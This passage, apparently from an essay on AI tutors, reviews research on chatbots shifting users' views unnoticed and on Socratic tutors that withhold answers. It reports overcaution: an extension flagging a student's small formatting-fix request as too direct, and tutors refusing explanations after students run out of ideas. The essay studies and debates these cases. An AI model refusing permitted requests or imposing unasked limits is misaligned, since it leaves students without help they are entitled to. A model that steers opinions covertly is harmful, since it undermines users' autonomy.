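People may not notice when a chatbot changes their views. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured participants' views on policy proposals and asked whether talking to the chatbot had changed any of them. Some participants talked to the chatbot about travel instead, to show how much views shift without a relevant conversation. A school could evaluate a history or ethics tutor the same way, since asking students whether the tutor respected their opinions would miss any influence they hadn't noticed.

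No experiment seems to have compared how leading and open questions from a tutor affect students' opinions. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, worry that chatbots will make students' ideas more alike by giving them finished answers and persuasive feedback. A tutor that only asks questions avoids giving finished answers, but students' ideas could still converge if it asks many of them the same leading question. The Learning Agency's *What Educational AI Should Refuse to Do* proposes that on matters of opinion, AI may raise objections and point out what a student has overlooked, but should leave the final judgment to the student.

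### Refusing a student who asks

Protecting one kind of control can take away another. In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 18 graduate students do programming or writing tasks with ChatGPT and an extension called ChatWise, which commented on their requests and prompted them to reflect. For example, when one student asked ChatGPT for possible options, ChatWise asked what the student had already considered.

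Researchers have separated three kinds of agency. Task agency is control over how the work proceeds, cognitive agency over which thinking to do oneself and which to hand to the AI, and interaction agency over when and how the AI takes part. A reminder to think first may strengthen cognitive agency, but it also delays the task, and a student who can't dismiss it has less control over the AI.

Some participants welcomed the reminders, and one said they helped to "snap out of autopilot mode". Others thought ChatWise misjudged them. One had finished a program and only wanted ChatGPT to fix a small formatting error, but got a red warning about asking for direct help. Another followed the advice to break a problem into smaller steps, and ChatWise then flagged the smaller requests as too direct. These students knew a lot about AI and were there to suggest improvements, so they may have been more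 critical than most. But the formatting example shows that a fixed rule against giving answers can fail when a student has already done the thinking.

The University of Kent's *Are We Teaching Students to Think* supports Socratic questioning but argues against rules that make it the only option. If a student asks for a clear explanation and gets only questions, the software restricts how the student may learn. Students who find the university's tool too restrictive will probably use another one, where nobody guides them.

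*Why Hobbled AI Tutors Do Not Prepare Students for Real Learning* (2026) argues that students learn habits suited to an AI that always refuses, and that these habits are useless with an ordinary chatbot. The post is by a teacher who had built a carefully Socratic tutor for a course, then tried it as a tired student would and got more questions when they wanted an explanation. It offers no data for its argument, and the robotics course suggests the opposite, since students who had used its Socratic tutor later asked an unrestricted chatbot for explanations more often than the others did.

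The reply is that refusing a student's request now can give the student more freedom later. Favero and colleagues write that students who rely on AI can fail to develop the skills they need when it is gone, and that scaffolding helps them become independent. The chess trial supports this reply, because the players wanted to improve and knew that the button was holding them back, but still pressed it. A student in the middle of a problem may ask for something they would not have chosen beforehand.

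But the trial supports refusing to give the answer only in some cases. Seeing the move did harm when the player could have found it, but little harm when the position was far too hard. Every player also got the alerts, so no one went entirely without help. The trial therefore doesn't support a tutor that keeps asking questions after a student has run out of ideas. The Learning Agency makes the same exception, writing that withholding an answer "should never mean abandoning a learner". The reply also depends on the tutor's help shrinking over time. If a tutor asks as many small questions in May as it did in September, later independence can't justify its refusal to give answers.

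Who makes the rule also matters. A student who turns on ChatGPT's study mode has chosen to get questions and can turn it off, while a student whose university requires it has no such choice. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* draws on motivation theory to warn that restrictions provoke resistance. It suggests that a tutor that detects possible copying should ask the student to explain the reasoning or to try a similar problem together. Students could also set their own limit before they start, for instance by choosing to see no solution until they have made two attempts. The chess players might have accepted such a limit in the first week, when they were pressing the button half as often.
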